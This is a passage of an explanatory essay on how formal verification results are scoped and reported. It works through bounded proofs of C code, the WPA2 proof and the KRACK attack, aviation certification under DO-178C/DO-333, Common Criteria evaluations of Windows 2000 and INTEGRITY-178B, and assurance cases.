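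The assumption that a small bound is enough to find bugs is particularly weak for C programs that copy data into a fixed-size buffer. The overflow occurs just past the end of the buffer, so the bound needed to reach it depends on the buffer size the programmer chose. That bound is 17 iterations for the name program and would be 4,097 for a 4,096-byte buffer.

In some cases a small model theorem can prove that a bounded check is enough. For certain kinds of formula, the theorem gives a threshold scope, and if there is no counterexample at that scope, there is none at any size. This is typically because any large counterexample would contain a small one. Suppose the property is "no two users have the same key", and deleting a user from a permitted state always leaves another permitted state. Any violation involves two users and one key. Deleting everyone else leaves a violation with two users,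 so a check with two users and one key is enough.

Momtahan's theorem applies to some of the types in a model, particularly those for which the system is data-independent, which roughly means that it stores, copies and compares values of the type but doesn't compute with them. User names often fit this description, but account balances do not. *Modal Object Diagrams* (2014) presents a tool that gives both complete and bounded results. When engineers check whether a design permits one specific example, the example determines the scope, and the answer is complete. When they check a rule that must hold in every case, they choose the scope themselves, and the bounded result is strictly weaker than the general one.

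### How many known bugs do bounded checks find?

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested bounded checks on known bugs. They took 89 published memory-safety defects from four operating systems for embedded devices (FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-ng and RIOT) and put them back into the code, usually by removing the check that had fixed each one. They then looked for the defects using unit proofs in CBMC.

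A unit proof is a short program that calls one function, or a small group of functions, with arbitrary inputs. Its writer has to choose how much code to include, how many times to unroll each loop, and what to assume about the code left out. *AutoSOUP* (2026), a later paper on generating unit proofs, calls these choices verification scope, loop bounds and environment model.

To limit bias, one author selected and reintroduced the defects, and others wrote the 73 unit proofs knowing only which functions to examine and that each had a defect. Knowing that a defect was present may have made them more persistent. They started every loop bound at 1 and raised it only when lines of code remained unreached. A proof was finished when it ran to completion, covered all reachable lines, and left no reported violation unexplained. The criteria did not require unwinding assertions to pass.

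| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Exposed by the finished proof | 66 |
| Exposed after raising a loop bound | 4 |
| Exposed after raising a limit on string length | 1 |
| Exposed after including another source file | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |
| Total | 89 |

The finished proofs exposed 74% of the defects, and larger bounds exposed another 9%. Most of the defects that needed a higher loop or string limit involved copying text into a fixed-size buffer, as in the name program. A single iteration reaches the line that copies a character, so the coverage rule gave no reason to raise the bound, but the overflow occurred several iterations later. One defect appeared only with strings of 32 characters, while the writers' default limit was 20.

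Of the 15 defects that the proofs missed altogether, six lay partly in another source file, and including that file made a machine with 188 GB of memory run out. For four more, the machine ran out of memory before anyone had reintroduced the defect. Two involved a standard text-formatting function that CBMC doesn't support, one depended on a timer event, one was in code that had changed too much, and one remains unexplained.

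The proofs also exposed 19 defects that nobody had been looking for: 12 reads and 5 writes outside the valid memory, one use of a null pointer and one arithmetic underflow. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed five of them, all rated highly severe. The median proof took only 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines of C.

### What "passed" should mean to a manager

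In the eight cases that needed larger bounds, and apparently also in the six where adding a file exhausted the memory, the first proof finished without reporting the defect. A manager who saw only a list of results would have seen "passed" beside these 14 of the 89 functions. A competent team can therefore follow a systematic method, get a clean result and still miss a serious bug of the kind it was checking for. The figure is not the probability that a function which passes is defective, because the researchers deliberately chose defective functions.

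The manager also can't tell a good proof from a poor one. FreeRTOS's engineers had already written unit proofs for eight of the functions. Amusuo and colleagues found that one of these, for a function that processes incoming network packets, reached only 10.76% of the code because a mistaken assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value. Another, for a function that handles DNS replies, reached 5.75%. A pass from either proof covers very little, and a coverage figure beside it would have exposed the problem immediately. However, the researchers found no new defects in the FreeRTOS functions, probably because the engineers had already found the defects there with their earlier proofs.

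Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 checks in 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani. Of these, 54% set loop bounds, 63% restricted the inputs, and 31% replaced some function with a simplified model. In 35 checks across ten projects, the property as written appeared to differ from what its author had meant. The typical check covered 98% of the code within its own scope, but coverage of the project as a whole fell as projects grew. Materialize, a database with more than a million lines of code, had only six checks, so a manager might learn little about the database even if all six passed.

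A useful report on a single function would fit in one sentence, such as "This function has no memory errors for packets of up to 1,500 bytes, assuming the caller supplies a valid pointer; all unwinding assertions passed and every line was covered." If the unwinding assertions did not pass, the sentence should give the number of iterations instead.

Lim and colleagues' account of the OSS-Verify proofs is a good recent example. The proofs have a 64 MB input limit, though they are not bounded model checking. Lim and colleagues state the limit and specify that the result holds under every operating-system response and memory layout in the model. They add that the limit is a parameter, which anyone can raise by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof. They also found that, across 29 libraries, the test programs call on average 22% of the functions available to users. Raising the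 input limit would not change that figure.

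## The Wi-Fi handshake: a verified design that was still attacked

Researchers can also verify a design without examining any code. A well-known case is WPA2, the Wi-Fi security protocol that most home internet connections still relied on in 2020. A proof published in 2005 covered its key exchange for any number of devices and connections, so it did not have the bounds that limit a model checker. In 2017 two other researchers showed how to read WPA2 traffic, and their attack did not contradict the proof.

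### Four messages and a packet counter

The IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the Wi-Fi standards, specified WPA2 under the name 802.11i. A client, such as a phone, and an access point, such as a home router, start with a shared master key, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. They never transmit it. Instead they use it to create a new session key in an exchange called the four-way handshake:

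1. The access point sends a random number, A.
2. The client chooses its own random number, B, computes the session key from the master key, A and B, and sends B.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends the client a group key, which protects broadcasts to all clients.
4. The client confirms that it has both keys.

Messages 2 to 4 carry a code computed with the session key, so an outsider can't forge them. When the client receives message 3, it installs the session key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The access point installs the key when it receives message 4. If message 4 doesn't arrive, the access point treats message 3 as lost and sends it again.

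To encrypt a packet, the sender uses the session key and a packet number to generate a string of bits, the keystream K, and combines it with the message M by the exclusive-or operation, ⊕. The packet number starts at zero when the sender installs the key and goes up with every packet. If it ever went back to zero under the same key, two packets would share a keystream, and anyone who recorded both could compute

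C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The keystream cancels out. An eavesdropper who can guess one message then has the other, without knowing the key.

### What the 2005 proof covered

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) uses a system of rules called Protocol Composition Logic. A researcher using this logic writes each party's role as a list of steps, such as sending a number or checking a code, and derives what that party can conclude at the end, even if an attacker alters and replays messages.

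They applied it to three parts of 802.11i: the four-way handshake, the exchange that distributes new group keys, and TLS, which office networks can use to agree on a master key and which also secures websites. They proved each part separately, then showed that the parts fit together. For example, TLS finishes with the guarantees that the four-way handshake requires at its start. This proved that the parties authenticate each other and that the keys stay secret.

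John Mitchell, one of the five researchers, described the scope of the proof carefully in his 2006 slides, *Network Security Protocols*. He listed four parts of 802.11i, the last being the encryption of data, and noted that the proof covered the first three. He also explained that a proof in a model means "No attack using only these attacker capabilities". The Stanford Security Lab's web page about the method, *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, has a table of what the group proved about each protocol, and the entry for 802.11i is "authentication, secrecy".

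Other summaries were easier to misread. Mitchell also concluded in the slides that 802.11i provides satisfactory data confidentiality, but this was a finding of the group's wider study, not a theorem. Changhua He drew the same conclusion in the abstract of a talk, *802.11i Security Analysis*, but began it with "Under our threat model". In their paper, He and colleagues wrote that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which an engineer might take to include resending a lost message. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the model as a straight line, in which each party works through its steps in order. In the standard, by contrast, a client that has finished the handshake goes back a step if message 3 arrives again.

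### The key reinstallation attack

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker relays messages between the client and the access point but holds back message 4, so the access point sends message 3 again and the client reinstalls the key it is already using. This resets the packet number to zero, so the client repeats its keystream. The attacker can then decrypt and replay messages under all three of WPA2's encryption schemes. Under one of them, GCMP, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

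In their paper, Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the attack did not violate the properties that others had proved. The attacker never learns the session key, and the client and access point are still talking to each other. But the models did not include key installation, so they did not specify when a party should install a key or prevent it from installing the same key twice. In his conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) added that researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption secure separately, but not in combination.

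In *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) reached the same diagnosis. He called the 2005 paper "good, important work" and thought its proof was probably correct. The proofs about encryption were also fine, provided packet numbers never repeat, but apparently nobody had checked whether the handshake guaranteed this. Green put much of the blame on the IEEE, which wrote its standards in private meetings and made them hard for outside researchers to obtain. Without the standard, nobody can check whether a proof's model of the protocol leaves something out.

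In a post titled *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the formal verification company Galois asked why the proofs had not prevented the attack. The post described "portions of the protocol" as formally verified, which is more accurate than calling WPA2 "proven secure".

### Was the proof worthless?

People encrypt their Wi-Fi to keep their traffic private, so a proof that the key stays secret might seem worthless if an attacker can still read the traffic. The proof may even have done harm by discouraging people from looking for attacks. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled being asked at a PhD defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. Vanhoef answered that it seemed so, given 14 years without attacks and a proof of security. If the person who went on to break WPA2 took the proof as evidence that it was secure, less specialised readers probably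 did too.

But the attacks that the proof rules out would have been worse than KRACK. An attacker who learned the session key could read and forge everything on the connection, without having to force a reset and then find packets that share a keystream. According to Cremers and colleagues, the main remaining attack on WPA2 before KRACK was guessing the password, which no proof about the handshake could rule out.

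The wider Stanford study also improved the standard. Message 1 carries no authentication code, so an attacker could forge it, make the client compute the wrong session key and prevent it from connecting. Mitchell reports that the IEEE's task group adopted the remedy, in which the client keeps its random number and recomputes the key when message 3 arrives. Another paper from the study, He and Mitchell's *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i* (2005), warned that no device should act as both client and access point under the same master key, because an attacker could then reflect the device's own messages back to it. A network operator can check and meet that condition.

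Cremers and colleagues make the more damaging criticism that the 2005 proof relied on a statement that the group key's sequence number only ever increases, which is not always true in devices that follow the standard. The model contradicted 802.11i on this point rather than just omitting part of it, so even a flawless proof would have been about a slightly different protocol.

### Repairing the design and checking it again

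Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 but argued for them only informally, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later, they bypassed both in *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018). One of their new attacks combined ordinary key messages with those that a client exchanges when it wakes from a power-saving mode. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than they had expected, and that a formal model of 802.11 would help.

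Cremers and colleagues built one for Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. The table compares it with the 2005 model.

| | 2005 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the protocol | TLS, four-way handshake, group-key exchange | Four-way handshake, group-key exchange, sleep mode, encryption of traffic |
| Order of steps | Straight line | Seven state machines, with resent messages and repeated handshakes |
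| Counters | Group-key sequence number only | Packet numbers and the counters in handshake messages |
| Reuse of a packet number | Not modelled | Gives the attacker the key |

The 2005 model simplified the order of steps, the counters and the encryption, and any one of these simplifications was enough to hide KRACK. Cremers and colleagues removed the countermeasures from their own model to check that it did not hide KRACK too, and the attacks appeared.

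The 2020 model is not fully realistic either. It assumes that reusing a packet number exposes the key, when in reality this exposes only some messages. It also lets devices send unencrypted messages after they have installed a key. Both changes help the attacker, so they are safe. The theorems rule out certain events in the model, such as the attacker learning a key. If the model includes every run of the real protocol, those events can't occur in the real protocol. The straight-line model of 2005 didn't meet this condition because it left out real runs. The 2020 model may also leave some out, because it doesn't allow a connection to carry out a four-way handshake and a group-key exchange at the same time, though Cremers and colleagues believe that the standard doesn't allow this either.

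"The session key stays secret" therefore means different things in the two papers. The claim is true of the unpatched protocol in the 2005 model, even after KRACK, but false in the 2020 model, where a repeated packet number counts as losing the key. The 2020 meaning is stronger and closer to what users care about.

Cremers and colleagues proved that, with two countermeasures in place, the master, session and group keys stay secret and the four-way handshake authenticates both sides. The secrecy results assume that the attacker has not obtained the relevant master keys by other means, such as watching someone type the password. Under the countermeasures, a client must not reset the packet number of a key it is currently using, and must delete the group key before it goes to sleep. Neither countermeasure changes the four messages of the handshake, which suggests that the part covered in 2005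 was sound.

Green thought the combination had gone unexamined because examining it was so hard, but a commenter on the post replied that it would have been easy if the IEEE had required a proof. The 2020 analysis needed about 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in around two hours of computing, and needed some manual guidance for those three. According to Cremers and colleagues, the most complicated part of proving the session key secret was showing that packet numbers never repeat, which earlier attempts to verify WPA2 had ignored.

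Cremers and colleagues claim to give the first argument of any kind that the patched protocol meets its security guarantees against complex modern attacks. They exclude side channels (leaks through timing, for example), the rest of the 802.11 standard and errors in individual products. Less obviously, they also exclude replayed broadcasts. An attacker could replay broadcasts if a client reinstalled an old group key, which the second countermeasure is meant to prevent. Such a replay violates none of the properties they proved, and they neither found a way to do it nor proved it impossible. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think they had verified that the countermeasure prevents these replays.

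### Claims about designs and claims about products

The phrase "verified design" can mislead people because the model may omit something the design allows, as in 2005, or because a product may not follow the design.

Omissions are hard to report because researchers often don't know which ones matter. No one could reasonably have expected a warning in 2005 that the model left out reinstallation. But researchers can list what the model includes, as Mitchell did with the three parts out of four, and anyone with the standard can then look for what is missing. They should state known simplifications as assumptions, in a form that an engineer can check. A full claim for the 2005 result might have read: "An attacker who controls the network cannot learn the session key or impersonate either party, assuming that each party carries out the steps of the handshake in order and never returns to an earlier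 one. The model does not include the encryption of data."

The second gap is between the design and the code. Green noted that Android 6 responded to the repeated message 3 by installing an all-zero key, which any attacker could guess. The negotiated key was still secret, but the phone was no longer using it. Windows and Apple's iOS also departed from the design, but this protected them from this form of the attack, because they rejected the repeated message that the standard's state machine accepts.

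The 2020 proof doesn't close this gap. It assumes that each handshake uses new random numbers, but Vanhoef and Piessens had found devices that reused them across handshakes. Another flaw, Kr00k, affected Wi-Fi chips that kept encrypting and sending messages after a client had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues rightly observe that Kr00k doesn't invalidate their results, since the fault was in the chips and not in the standard, but the proof didn't protect people who owned those chips.

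A claim about a design should therefore name the document and version that the researchers modelled, including any patches, and state that the proof doesn't cover implementations. A manufacturer that wants to cite the proof has to add evidence about its own code. "Our router uses a formally verified protocol" gives the customer no such evidence. A more useful statement would be: "Researchers have proved that WPA2 with two countermeasures keeps its keys secret. Version 3.1 of our firmware includes both, and we have tested, but not proved, that it follows the standard."

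## How certifiers credit formal results: airliner software and Common Criteria

Certifiers examine the verification evidence for airliners and for some computers that governments buy, whereas the owner of a Wi-Fi router has to take the manufacturer's word that it follows a verified design. Aviation authorities credit a proof one certification objective at a time. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, formal evidence counts towards a single grade for the whole product.

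### Objectives for airborne software

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American and European authorities accept for airborne software. The number of objectives it sets depends on how serious a software failure could be, from 26 for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, to 71 for Level A, where a failure could bring down an aircraft.

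Many objectives concern requirements, which engineers write in two layers. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, and a low-level requirement describes what a single function must compute. The applicant (the company seeking approval) must show that the compiled program meets both and handles abnormal inputs. The usual evidence is testing and a measurement of how much of the code the tests execute. At level C, the tests must reach every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

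DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, lets formal analysis meet some of these objectives. The applicant must show that the method is sound and usually also qualify the tool, which means documenting why people can depend on it. Formal tools had rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, so in 2014 the agency commissioned a study of whether qualifying them was feasible.

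Measuring which code the tests executed makes no sense for a proof, because a proof doesn't execute anything. DO-333 therefore substitutes four activities, which Moy and Ledinot call cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous:

- **Cover:** prove every requirement and justify every assumption.
- **Complete:** show that the requirements specify an output for every input.
- **Dataflow:** show that the outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intended.
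- **Extraneous:** look for code that corresponds to no requirement.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used proof instead of some unit tests, which check functions one at a time, on parts of the critical software in the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It calls this method unit proof. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes how Airbus introduced it for a critical A380 application. DO-333 did not exist at the time, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative way of complying with the previous standard, DO-178B.

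The objective is that the compiled code meets its low-level requirements. Engineers write each requirement as a contract that sets conditions on a function's inputs and outputs, then write the function in C. A proof tool then tries to show that the code fulfils the contract.

Suppose a function receives a commanded rudder angle x and a limit L, and must keep the angle within the limit. The contract could be:

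- if x > L, return L;
- if x < −L, return −L;
- if −L ≤ x ≤ L, return x.

A tester might set L to 25 and try x values of −40, −25, 0, 25 and 40. These five tests would probably execute every statement, but a proof covers every value of x and every permitted value of L.

The cover activity includes checking which values of L to permit. If L is −5 and x is 0, the first two conditions both hold, and the function would have to return −5 and 5 at once. The contract therefore needs the assumption that L is never negative, and someone must show that all code that calls the function respects it.

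For the complete activity, the engineer checks that the three conditions cover all inputs. If the third condition had been −L < x < L, the contract would specify no output for x = L, and a function that returned zero there would pass. At Airbus, the tool checks that the contract specifies a behaviour for all inputs, and an engineer checks by hand that it gives the value of each output. Neither check can find a requirement that nobody thought of, such as a smaller rudder limit at high speed.

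The dataflow activity would reveal a function that also read the airspeed when the design did not call for it. The remaining check is for extraneous code. The proof already covers all code that can run, so an engineer reviews the source for code that can't. DO-333 requires a person or a non-formal analysis to do this, because a formal tool that found all such code would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

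The proofs also depend on work outside the proof tool. One condition of Airbus's use of its first tool, Caveat, was the assumption that the program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero (Correnson's 2017 slides, *From 80% to 99%*). Airbus has other tools to look for those. The proofs are about C code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output, so Airbus analyses that output to check that compilation preserved the proved properties. It still tests the software against the high-level requirements, which it writes in ordinary language, and tests timing and interaction with hardware.

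Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with this extra work. Much of the saving comes in maintenance, since engineers can rerun the automated proof process when the code changes. The later gains are probably larger. Correnson's title refers to the share of proofs that Caveat's successor completes automatically. A rise from 80% to 99% reduces the number that need human help from 2,000 to 100 in every 10,000. These are the users' and toolmakers' own accounts, and employees of Airbus and of AdaCore, which sells a proof tool, co-wrote the 2013 article.

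The same article describes an experiment at Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets. Engineers proved a few hundred properties of flight control software, in units of about 50,000 lines of C, to show that abnormal inputs could not break its internal assumptions. One automatic method proved about 85% of the properties, and a second handled the rest. Dassault had previously justified these properties by hand because it considered tests for them costly and inconclusive. The proofs strengthened the evidence for an objective but did not replace any tests, so Dassault could not calculate a saving from past test costs.

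NASA expected applicants to need guidance beyond DO-333. For NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (an automatic method that tracks the range of values each variable can take) to an example flight guidance system. The report shows the evidence that each method could contribute to certification but, according to its abstract, is not a complete certification effort.

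DO-178C credit covers only whether software implements its requirements. Moy and Ledinot limit their claim accordingly, writing that since 1992 nobody had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation of software requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight control function, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS seems to have done what its requirements specified, in which case a proof that the code met them would have succeeded.

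### How Common Criteria grades a product

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from a security target, in which the vendor describes the product, its security functions, the threats it should counter and the conditions it needs. The target may follow a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, often written by a government agency. The vendor pays an approved laboratory to check the product against the target, and a national body oversees the work.

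The target also specifies the evidence that the laboratory must examine. Vendors usually choose one of seven standard packages, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. EAL1 to EAL3 need no semiformal or formal evidence. "Semiformal" means written in a restricted notation with a defined meaning, such as a state diagram. The table gives the requirements for EAL4 to EAL7 under version 2.3 of the standard, current in 2005.

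| Level | Security policy | Description of interfaces | High-level design | Low-level design | Link between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | Informal | Informal | Informal | Informal | Informal |
| EAL5 | Formal | Semiformal | Semiformal | Informal | Semiformal |
| EAL6 | Formal | Semiformal | Semiformal | Semiformal | Semiformal |
| EAL7 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Semiformal | Formal where both descriptions are formal |

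Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the source code. The laboratory examines the code, but review and testing can be enough to show that it matches the design. A product at EAL7 may therefore have a weaker formal result than seL4, whose proof covers the C code.

Higher levels also require more testing, stricter control of development and a search for weaknesses that a more capable attacker could exploit. A level measures how much evidence the laboratory examined for the claims in the security target, so a product with modest claims can have a high level.

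### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002 Microsoft got Windows 2000 certified at EAL4, with an additional requirement on procedures for fixing flaws. The certification took three years and millions of dollars, according to *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (Bekker, 2002).

Windows met the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency wrote for general-purpose systems. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. It requires only EAL3, so Microsoft supplied more evidence than necessary, but the extra evidence did not make Windows suitable for a more hostile environment.

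The profile also assumes that every system the product communicates with is under the same management and security rules. An office computer that loaded a page from the public internet did not meet this condition. The *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) from NIAP, the American body that oversaw the evaluation, repeats the condition and describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". It limits the result to three editions of Windows with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, and states that the report is not a government endorsement.

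None of these limits appears in Microsoft's press release (2002). It quotes Richard Clarke, a White House adviser, who said the certificate gave customers "a higher level of assurance". John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, conceded that no computing environment was likely to be totally secure, but recommended that such certification be a top criterion for all software purchases. That advice helps only buyers who compare the threats in the profile with the threats they face.

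An interview that Microsoft (2002) published the same day described the certificate as the "highest level", although the scale goes up to EAL7. There was some basis for this, since American laboratories were accredited only for EAL1 to EAL4, and the standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economic for an existing product. Microsoft later went further in a blog post about the next versions of Windows. The post's title, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, continues with "here's a measure of how secure" those versions are.

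Technical readers had trouble with the levels too. Soon after the announcement, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, signing as jim, quoted the standard's description of EAL4 and asked for a more formal account of how EAL3 and EAL4 products differ. That description calls for analysis of the low-level design and "a subset of the implementation". Microsoft's release, by contrast, said the laboratory had done exhaustive testing at source-code level.

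In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluated configuration had the flaw, but the certificate was still accurate because the profile did not cover hostile outsiders or connections to unmanaged networks. Strictly, installing Microsoft's patch took a system out of the evaluated configuration, so administrators could not fix the flaw and keep to that configuration.

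### INTEGRITY-178B and the label EAL6+

INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, went through a much harder evaluation. It is a separation kernel, a small operating system that divides a computer into partitions and lets them communicate only as a configuration file permits. The evaluation began in April 2005, according to Green Hills Software (2005), and the NSA finished trying to break into the kernel in August 2008.

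INTEGRITY-178B had to meet an NSA profile for "High Robustness", which requires formal evidence and resistance to attackers with high attack potential. Its public sec-certs record, *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, lists codes for a formal model of the security policy and a formal demonstration that the descriptions of the product correspond to each other. Outside such a profile, Common Criteria requires the formal demonstration only at EAL7. The sec-certs record for Windows 2000 lists the informal versions of both.

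| | Windows 2000 | INTEGRITY-178B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated product | Three editions with named updates | One kernel version on one processor card |
| Expected attackers | Casual or inadvertent | High attack potential |
| Formal evidence | None | Policy model; correspondence between descriptions |
| Official finding | EAL4 plus flaw remediation | High Robustness |
| Vendor's description | "Highest level" | "EAL6+" |

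In November 2008 Green Hills Software (2008) announced the world's first EAL6+ certificate for an operating system. But NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) had found that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". The NSA's profile replaced many standard requirements with its own, and the result did not match any of the seven EAL packages. The paperwork was inconsistent, because the EAL6+ label also appears in the security target and in the official record.

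The larger overclaim was about security. The press release called INTEGRITY "The Only Secure Operating System" and promised control systems "that cannot be hacked". It correctly pointed out that rival products' certificates covered only inadvertent or casual attacks, but gave less attention to the limits of INTEGRITY's own certificate. The NSA had established that the kernel resisted skilled attackers in one configuration, on an embedded card with a PowerPC processor. The evaluation left out device drivers with full privileges, a file system, user logins and the applications that would run in the partitions, all of which are part of a "control system".

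The NIAP report assumes physical protection and a trained, trusted person to write the configuration file. It also discusses covert channels, through which programs in separate partitions could signal each other indirectly, for example by varying how long they use the processor. The kernel could eliminate most of these channels and slow down the rest, with some loss of performance. Customers who needed a specific limit on leakage would have to do further analysis, which Green Hills Software would support under contract.

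Green Hills Software was also wrong about its competitors when it wrote in the release that EAL4+ requires no examination of source code. EAL4 requires a subset of the code to be examined. Both companies had misdescribed EAL4 to their own advantage, Microsoft by overstating what it involves and Green Hills by understating it.

In describing its own product, Green Hills Software listed "formal correspondence between design and implementation" among the profile's requirements. A reader could take this to mean a proof about the source code, which the standard did not require. NIAP's report doesn't make clear what was proved, because it lists codes for the formal evidence without stating any theorem, and the detailed reasons for each verdict are in a proprietary document.

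In the trade press, *Green Hills Software obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification* (McHale, 2008) condensed the result further, reporting that INTEGRITY had achieved the NSA's highest level for software security. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a certificate for a newer version with networking features and a file system, again labelled EAL6+. In 2011 the NSA withdrew the High Robustness profile, on the grounds that conformance alone did not give enough confidence in a larger system containing the product.

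### Credit for an objective and credit for a product

An aviation authority accepts a unit proof for a named objective and a named set of functions. The proof removes only certain tests from the plan. Nobody has to decide whether the aircraft's software as a whole is "verified". If the proof leaves part of an objective unmet, the applicant has to cover that part with other evidence.

Common Criteria does not reduce the testing required in return for formal evidence. The developers of INTEGRITY supplied formal evidence and also had automated tests that exercised every instruction and branch. Formal work under Common Criteria is therefore mostly an extra cost for the vendor, who can recover it only if customers value the grade. This gives the vendor a reason to advertise the grade heavily, whereas Airbus benefits from unit proof without needing to advertise it to passengers.

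A single grade is also a poor record of a partial result. A vendor could prove its source code correct and still miss EAL5 because of inadequate documentation, and another could reach EAL7 without proving anything about its source code. The plus sign adds little information because it can stand for any additional requirement. On the Windows certificate, it stood for procedures for fixing flaws.

Common Criteria is more open than DO-178C. Anyone can read the security targets and validation reports for Windows and INTEGRITY and compare them with the press releases. Applicants under DO-178C show their evidence to the authority but usually keep it confidential, so outsiders cannot check which objectives a proof met.

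Vendors can also misuse the aviation levels. The 2008 release lists a DO-178B Level A certification among INTEGRITY's credentials, alongside industrial and medical approvals. Aviation authorities approve software as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment, so approval in one aircraft shows that the supplier can produce the evidence but doesn't automatically carry over to another. Neither scheme quantifies the chance that an accepted proof is wrong.

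### The schemes in 2025 and 2026

Some countries have moved away from Common Criteria's general-purpose evaluation assurance levels (EALs). NIAP, the US scheme, stopped awarding them more than a decade ago and now evaluates products against profiles that contain tests for each type of product. Since 2014, countries in the international recognition arrangement have generally accepted each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or for profiles they developed together. The levels are still used elsewhere, especially for smart-card chips. The 2022 edition of the standard requires a formal policy model from EAL6 upwards, whereas version 2.3 required one from EAL5.

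The European Union's scheme, EUCC, began operating in February 2025. It is based on Common Criteria but has two main grades, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators considered. Buyers still have to read the security target to find out which functions and configuration the certificate covers.

DO-178C and DO-333 remained the accepted standards for conventional airborne software in 2025. They fit machine learning badly, because no engineer writes a low-level requirement for each weight in a neural network. Showing that the requirements cover every input is a particular problem. Three conditions are enough for the rudder function, but nobody can write an equivalent list for a network that has to recognise a runway in a camera image. A proof can still establish narrower properties, such as that small changes to an input do not change the output, which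 the ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses.

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance on machine learning that treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is robust. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of regulatory specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Meanwhile, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft.

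## Putting a formal result into an assurance case

Aviation standards such as DO-333 tell applicants what evidence to supply with a proof. In an assurance case, developers instead write their own argument that a system is safe or secure, and an assessor looks for faults in it. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) traces the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that prescriptive safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The offshore oil, rail and defence industries now use safety cases, as do the makers of some medical devices.

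### Where the proof enters

An assurance case is structured like a tree, with a claim about the system at the top, such as "the rudder controls will not damage the aircraft". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, with a reason at each step why the smaller claims are sufficient. The bottom of the tree consists of evidence, such as test reports, and assumptions.

A proof enters an assurance case as evidence, at the bottom of the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat verification as a calculation that engineers do outside the case. The case contains only a simple claim, such as "source code x satisfies specification y", with a record of who verified it and how.

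They also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. An argument has to connect a claim about something measured, such as "The proof tool reported success for this file and this contract", to a claim about something useful, such as "The function keeps every command within the limit". The connection usually depends on side claims, which are conditions that must be true for a step in the argument to hold. A proof needs at least four side claims. The table applies them to the rudder function discussed under DO-333, which receives a commanded angle x and returns the nearest angle between −L and L.

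| Side claim | For the rudder function | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Every angle between −L and L is safe | Structural analysis, flight tests, expert review |
| The model matches the system | The compiled program behaves as the C code does in the tool's model | Analysis of the compiler's output, tests on the flight computer |
| The tool is sound | The tool reports success only if the code meets its contract | Tool qualification, a second proof checker |
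| The assumptions hold in use | L is never negative, and no run-time errors occur | Proofs about the code that calls the function, separate error analysis |

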